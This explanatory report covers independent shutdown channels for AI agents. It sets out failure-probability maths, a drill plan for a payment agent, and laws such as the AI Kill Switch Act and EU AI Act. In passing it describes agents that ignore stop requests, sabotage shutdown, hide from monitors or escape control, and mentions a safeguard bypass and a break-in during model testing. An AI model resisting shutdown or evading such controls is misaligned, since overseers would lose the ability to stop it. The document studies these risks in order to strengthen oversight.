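Let λ be the rate at which a channel develops hidden faults, and *T* the time between tests. Suppose that each test finds every fault and that operators repair it at once. At a time *t* after a test, the probability that one channel is dead is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when that is small. It rises from zero to about λ*T* just before the next test, so its average is

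λ*T*/2

For two independent channels tested at the same time, the probability that both are dead is about (λ*t*)². Averaged over the interval, this is

(λ*T*)²/3

Multiplying the two single-channel averages would give only (λ*T*)²/4, which is too low because each channel's chance of having failed peaks at the same time, shortly before their next test.

Engineers call this average the probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also define it as the average fraction of a test interval for which the system is down. The table lists this probability and the equivalent downtime per year for λ = 0.1 per year, which means each channel develops one hidden fault every ten years on average.

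| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.05 (18 days) | 0.004 (36 hours) |
| Two independent channels | 0.0033 (29 hours) | 0.00002 (12 minutes) |
| Two channels, with 5 per cent of faults shared | 0.006 (2 days) | 0.0002 (2 hours) |

The last row adds a term for shared faults, βλ*T*/2, which appears in Knowt's study notes, *Safety Instrumented Systems*. Monthly testing makes a double failure 144 times less likely if the channels are independent, but only about 25 times less likely if they share 5 per cent of their faults. Monthly testing still shortens the time a shared fault can go unnoticed, whereas adding a third channel with the same weakness would not.

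Operators can also test the channels at different times. The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2023) covers both synchronised and staggered tests. If operators test one channel halfway between tests of the other, the average probability that two independent channels have both failed falls to 5(λ*T*)²/24, about 37 per cent less than with simultaneous tests. Staggering can also reveal a shared fault sooner, provided that operators check the other channel immediately after finding a failure in one.

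These figures hold only if operators test both channels completely. If they never test the backup, there is a 39 per cent chance that it will have failed within five years. If a monthly test misses one fault in ten, the missed faults build up at 0.01 a year, so after five years there is about a 5 per cent chance that one of them has disabled the channel. That is more than ten times the 0.4 per cent in the table for a single channel with monthly tests.

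Testing more often is not always better. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that a test can take a component out of service, wear it out, introduce a defect or end with someone restoring it incorrectly. If each test makes a channel unavailable for a time τ, its average unavailability is about

λ*T*/2 + τ/*T*

The channel's total unavailability is lowest when the test interval is *T* = √(2τ/λ). For a one-hour test and the same fault rate, the best interval is about 17 days. Restoring the channel incorrectly after a test can add more unavailability than the test itself. If one monthly test in 100 leaves the channel switched off until the next, that adds almost 0.01 to its unavailability, more than twice the 0.004 due to ordinary hidden faults. A quick check that the channel is active again is therefore worth adding to every test.

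### Starship's late breakup

A shutdown channel can deliver its signal but take too long to have an effect. Large rockets carry a flight termination system, which uses explosives meant to tear open the tanks and destroy the rocket before it can hit people. During the first launch of SpaceX's Starship with its Super Heavy booster, on 20 April 2023, the rocket lost steering and began to tumble.

The onboard safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023). *Starship after the dust settles* (Foust, 2023) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, estimated the delay at about 40 seconds. SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected, according to the space journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan.

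The weak point was therefore probably the explosive's effect on the tanks. Musk said that the explosive cord needed to be much longer, and that denser air lower down had probably helped to break up the rocket. An engineer who studied the video told O'Callaghan that gas had begun venting just after three minutes, possibly because the charges had gone off. The rocket broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight* (2023). That timing is consistent with the charges puncturing the tanks without destroying them, but the full investigation report is not public.

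A second destruct command would not have helped if both commands fired the same inadequate charges. A faster decision would also have made little difference. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while an automatic system takes milliseconds, but this rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds after the command.

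SpaceX added explosive charges to both stages before the next flight, as NASASpaceflight (2023) reported. The company also said it had "enhanced and requalified" the safety system. The FAA's letter refers to 63 corrective actions from the investigation, including further analysis and testing of that system.

For an AI agent, a message that the host has accepted a command to delete a machine is the equivalent of detonators firing. Operators still need to know when the agent's last action reached the outside world.

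### A test programme for the payment agent

The company with the payment agent has a stop button and an arrangement to phone its bank. Before testing them, it has to decide how quickly each must stop payments. It might allow one minute for the button and 15 minutes for the call, based on how much money the agent could send in that time.

During the test, the agent should run with its normal runtime, permissions and route to the bank. To keep the test safe, the operators can have it send one penny every second between two of the company's own accounts. Testing a copy of the agent against an imitation bank is useful for finding bugs, but it cannot show that the real bank will block the real account.

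They should then use each channel without help from the other. "Disabled" in the table means unavailable to the people doing the test. A supervisor stands by to restore everything if the agent starts doing harm.

| Test | What the operators disable | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | The arrangement with the bank | Last payment within one minute |
| Phone call to the bank | The stop button, office network and company login | Last payment within 15 minutes |
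| Deliberate small faults, one at a time | One ordinary component for each test | The agent keeps working |
| Return to service | Nothing | Both channels work and the agent resumes only with approval |

Cutting off the office network during the phone test can reveal a forgotten dependency, such as a bank code stored in an online document. Facebook's drills had missed this kind of failure.

The clock should start when someone decides to stop the agent, because finding a phone and proving one's identity to the bank are part of the channel. It should stop at the last payment in the bank's records. Suppose an administrator spends 30 seconds logging in and then presses the button. The web page shows "stopped" two seconds later, but queued payments keep reaching the bank until 41 seconds after the press. The channel took 71 seconds, which exceeds its one-minute limit.

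The operators then need to keep watching, in case the agent restarts or a scheduled payment goes out later. They can watch until every scheduled job should have run, or inspect the queue and confirm that the bank would refuse each payment in it.

The company should also run some tests while the agent is busy, since Summer Yue's agent failed only on her full-sized inbox. It could test the payment agent during a conversation long enough for the runtime to summarise it, while many sub-agents are working at once, and during a tool call that never finishes. The company should also call the bank at night if the agent works at night.

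A cooperative agent can make a weak channel appear to work by stopping when asked. To check for this, the operators can repeat the tests after replacing the agent with a simple program that has the same permissions, ignores requests to stop and keeps trying to send penny payments. If the payments still stop, the channel does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The program would not search for ways around the block, so security testers would have to look for those separately.

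Tests for false shutdown need equal care. Operators can restart the login service, interrupt the network for a few seconds or send the agent an invoice containing the word "stop". None of these should stop the agent unless the operators have chosen to stop it in that case, for example when its permissions expire during a long outage.

A live drill should start with harmless payments at a quiet time, because it may interrupt useful work and could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If managers skipped the drill for these reasons, the channel would first be used in an emergency, with real payments and no supervisor ready to restore the other controls.

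### How much a pass is worth after an update

Operators can stop software far more often than Apollo's engineers could fire a charge. If an automated test takes one minute, 300 tests take five hours. If all 300 succeed, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that the channel fails less than about once in 100 attempts under those conditions. Showing that the channel meets NASA's goal would take about 30,000 successful tests, or three weeks.

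If the company updates the agent every week, the software will change before that test ends. Running ten tests at once would shorten the testing to about two days, but all ten might miss the same unusual input, just as Google's gradual rollout missed one in 2025. Repeating one easy stop thirty thousand times also provides little evidence that the channel would work during a frozen tool call.

The phone call can be tested far fewer times. Twelve successful monthly calls are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. The company can also measure the margin, as NASA did with initiators. If all 12 calls took between two and four minutes, that is better evidence of meeting a 15-minute limit than if several took 14. However, these times provide little evidence about the risk that nobody answers one night.

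How far an old test result can be trusted depends on what has changed since the test. New wording in the agent's emails probably does not affect the bank's block, but a new payment program might create another route to the bank. The operators should repeat the full set of tests after any change to the agent's runtime, permissions or payment method. They should call the bank again when either side changes its staff or procedures.

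Shutdown channels need regular tests because a cloud provider or bank can change something without telling the operators. A short automatic test could follow every update, and a monthly drill could use the phone and the real bank account. Each result should record the software versions and settings in use, so that the operators know which system passed.

Developers can also preserve the value of old tests by keeping the shutdown program small and separate and rarely changing it, much as NASA kept its proven controllers in 1965. The program would still need testing after changes elsewhere, because an updated agent might be able to pay in a new way that the program does not block.

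## Do laws and standards require independent shutdown channels?

Few AI laws require a way to stop a running system, so the company with the payment agent would run its monthly drills by choice. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop something. Three of those apply to an AI system in operation, and the other four cover services, licences or sales. None provides for stopping an agent at several points at once.

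Laws can set different requirements for stopping an AI agent. A law may require only that a stop exists, in which case the payment company could comply with its button. A stricter law would require the stop to survive one failure, so that payments still end if the button's server crashes. A law could also require independent channels, so that a single cause, such as a broken company login, cannot disable them all.

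### An order that went through the company

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the order, with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected cyber-defence and infrastructure organisations could use it. The Commerce Department's order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing the models.

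The department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

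Officials had no switch of their own, so the order worked only because Anthropic's staff carried it out with the company's controls. Giving a government the power to order a stop lets another party decide on one but adds no other way to carry it out.

The stop also went further than the order by cutting off Americans, so it was a false shutdown for any American company whose agent depended on Fable 5.

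### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the order, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a power designed for stopping AI. Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) complained in its 23 July statement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and cited the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier.

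Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It covers such a system only if the company operating it also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company with the payment agent would have no duties under the bill, although its model provider might.

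A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Suspending one account could cause less disruption than June's withdrawal did, but a company that didn't know its users' nationalities still couldn't sort them by nationality. The four actions also don't require four separate channels, since a company could perform all of them from one control panel behind one login and still comply.

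The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident qualifies if an AI system's unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also qualifies if the system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides from a monitor or escapes its developer's control, even if this has not yet caused harm.

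The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have covered one of the two incidents its sponsors used to justify it.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

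The House bill does not require the controls to be tested before an order arrives, so their first real use could be in an emergency. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company repairs the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the login for a company's only shutdown controls broke, the company could go a month without a working control and pay no penalty. If nobody tested the controls, the outage could last even longer, because the 30 days start only when the company discovers the defect.

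The bill would leave some details to the Secretary, who would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup. The Secretary would also have to consider whether stopping a system could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is a concern about false shutdowns. Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could recommend independent channels.

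In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ended.

An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, came closer to requiring a second channel. Perez notes that it would have required model developers and some operators of large computing clusters to maintain a shutdown capability. If a developer's controls had failed, the cluster operator might still have been able to stop the model. But the bill did not require the two shutdown capabilities to be independent, so they could have shared a login or network. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

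### The EU AI Act

The European Union has enacted a stop requirement for high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*), but it does not apply yet. High-risk systems include those used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, covered by Annex I. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

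Under the EU AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act does not define a safe state. For an agent that updates a ledger and controls the heating, the safe state could depend on which part stops first.

Lawmakers postponed the requirement in 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A European standard on human oversight might add detail, but the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, described it as still under development in December 2025.

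Article 14 does not require the stop to survive a fault or to have a backup. Perez quotes an introductory note to the Act that calls for built-in limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". That would make the stop independent of the agent, but the stop could still depend on a shared login or network. Such notes help courts interpret the Act but create no duties by themselves.

A different part of the Act covers redundancy. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes redundancy optional. Robustness here means that the AI system copes with errors and faults, and features that help it do so, such as automatic restarts, can make the system harder to shut down.

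The Act does require duplicate human checks for one use, identifying people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Like Apollo's two relays in series, the two people guard against an unwanted action. Article 14 has no comparable rule to guard against a stop that fails.

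Private companies have the power to use the stop, and no public authority may operate it. A company using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Authorities can, however, restrict or recall a system, and the European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model.

South Korea has the opposite gap. The head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company might be unable to obey an order. After a serious incident, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and lets state agencies order a suspension when necessary. Perez finds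 no duty in either country to coordinate a stop across several points.

### Advice for companies that deploy agents

Voluntary guidance on agents is more specific than these laws. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports on the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February. The profile's recommendations extend a voluntary US government framework for managing AI risks.

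The profile recommends an automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a set threshold, a manual method as a last resort, and safeguards to prevent the agent from getting around them, according to a critique published by Stanford Law School. Having both methods would help if the automatic monitor missed a danger that a person noticed. But if both sent their commands to the same runtime, neither would work when that runtime froze.

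The critique argues that some of the profile's checks come too late. The profile suggests human review after an agent has worked unsupervised for a certain time or made a certain number of calls to other software. An agent may have planned a task, used several tools and delegated work before reaching either limit. The author would instead require a person to approve each sensitive action before the agent takes it.

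This objection is strong for payments, because the money may be unrecoverable by the time someone reviews them, but weaker for drafting a report that someone will read anyway. Something outside the agent, such as the bank, also has to enforce the approval requirement, or the agent might proceed without approval.

The critique also recommends combining a stop command with limits on spending and speed, a way to reverse changes, and quarantine for the stopped agent. These come from the author's own catalogue of 48 controls, which the critique promotes. The controls may not back one another up, because a spending limit leaves the agent running and quarantine may depend on the same network as the stop command.

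On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with five other security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. As quoted by TinyFish, it tells organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This supports building a second shutdown channel, but the guidance is not binding.

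### Older rules for reactors and machines

US rules for nuclear reactors come much closer to Apollo's approach. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* added them to the federal regulations in 1971. Applicants for a construction permit must state their main design criteria. The rules cover design, reliability and testability, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996).

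A reactor's protection system detects dangerous conditions and triggers a shutdown. The regulations require that no single failure prevent it from doing so, and they count several breakdowns with a common cause as a single failure. Two stop buttons behind one login would not meet this requirement, because a login failure could disable both.

Designers must also make the channels independent and, where practical, base them on different operating principles. Operators must be able to test each channel separately while the reactor is running. If the ordinary control equipment fails, adequate protection must remain in place, and if the protection system itself fails, it must fail into a safe state. A comparable rule for AI agents would require the shutdown channel to keep working when the agent's runtime fails.

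The US criteria also require two independent systems, based on different principles, for controlling the chain reaction. One uses control rods, while the other may be a slower system for planned changes in power. This is less demanding than the CANDU design because it does not require both systems to shut the reactor down quickly.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment that uses electronics or software, is more flexible. Designers assess the danger and then choose one of four safety levels. For equipment that rarely has to act, the lowest level allows one failure in every 10 to 100 attempts. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

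The standard also limits how far designers can rely on a single piece of hardware. It uses a measure called hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults that equipment can survive while still doing its job. Two parallel channels have a tolerance of one if either can act alone. Consider a complex electronic part for which 60 to 90 per cent of failures are either safe or dangerous but detected by the part itself. Under the standard's usual method, one such part can support only the lowest level, two in parallel can support the second, and three can support the third.

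Designers must also account for common causes of failure, and can use the beta-factor model to do so. They can't claim credit for extra hardware against a bug that every copy shares. If two elements are sufficiently independent, designers can claim one level more against design mistakes than either element could support alone. This credit is modest compared with multiplying two small failure probabilities, which is appropriate given the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

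Standards for machinery define the stop itself in more detail. Perez cites ISO 13850, on emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines. The second standard describes three ways to stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

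An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1. Killing an agent's process resembles category 0, while letting it finish a ledger entry before killing it resembles category 1. A pause that leaves the agent's credentials active is closer to category 2, so it would not count as an emergency stop under an equivalent rule for agents.

An emergency stop must override the machine's other functions, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The standards do not require two fully independent channels on every machine. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, requires greater reliability where the risk is higher. Redundant designs must score at least 65 out of 100 points for precautions against failures with a common cause. Using different technologies or designs for the channels earns points but is not compulsory.

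People may not press a stop button even when it is clearly marked. Perez describes a February 2026 accident in which a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. A second button would not have solved that problem. To stop an AI agent, someone likewise has to recognise an emergency and know that they are allowed to act.

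| Text | Must a stop exist? | Must it survive one failure? | Must its channels be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, not enacted | Yes, for the largest providers | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No | No |
| Berkeley profile, voluntary | Recommended | Partly, through automatic and manual methods | Recommended only in relation to the agent |
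| US reactor criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes, with different principles where practical |
| IEC 61508, usually voluntary | If the risk assessment calls for one | Depends on the safety level and equipment | Designers must account for shared causes |
| Machinery standards | Yes, for most machines | Depends on the risk | Redundant designs must limit shared causes |

### Should the law require independence?

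One reason to require independent shutdown channels is that a company saves money by omitting a backup, while other people may suffer if the only channel fails. Customers cannot easily tell whether a system has a backup until something goes wrong. A legal duty could also keep a careful company from losing business to a competitor that charges less because it omits the backup.

Independent channels may also need cooperation from other firms. The payment company's phone call to its bank works only because the bank has agreed to block the agent. Perez cites the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008 and required help from antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers to contain. A participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". No law in Perez's survey requires the firms behind an AI agent to help one another stop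 it.

The opposing argument is that agents vary too much for one prescribed design. A second channel may cost more than it saves for an agent that sorts email, while a hospital may need an advisory mode as well as a complete shutdown. Each extra channel can also cause a false shutdown or give an impostor another way in. If a law required only that there be two channels, companies could comply with two buttons that shared a login.

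Perez would require companies to maintain a stop at each of several sites, including the model, its connections to tools, the servers, the processors and the power supply. They would also need a binding plan for using these stops together. This would fill a gap, because no law in the survey covers the agent's own server, the processors or the power supply. But stops at separate sites are not necessarily independent, because the model provider typically controls both the model and the servers it runs on. One broken login could disable both stops.

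Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence. This would give regulators a fail-safe channel that did not depend on the AI company's software. However, a long outage at the renewing authority could stop many systems that were working properly.

Agents vary widely, which is a good reason not to write a particular design into law, but a law could still require a result. It could require operators of agents that could cause serious harm to disable each shutdown channel in turn and show that another still stops the agent within a set time. It could also require them to list what the channels share and explain why no likely single cause would disable them all. For an agent that could do little damage, one tested shutdown channel would be enough.

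IEC 61508 already scales its requirements to the danger in this way. The EU could build on Article 14, which requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". In the United States, the voluntary standards proposed in the House bill could describe suitable tests, but Congress would have to go further to require companies that deploy agents to keep their shutdown channels independent.

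Enforcement would be harder than for reactors, whose designers need approval before they build. Regulators could not approve every weekly update to an AI agent in advance, so they would have to rely largely on operators' own test records. Inspectors could then choose some agents and watch their operators disable a channel.
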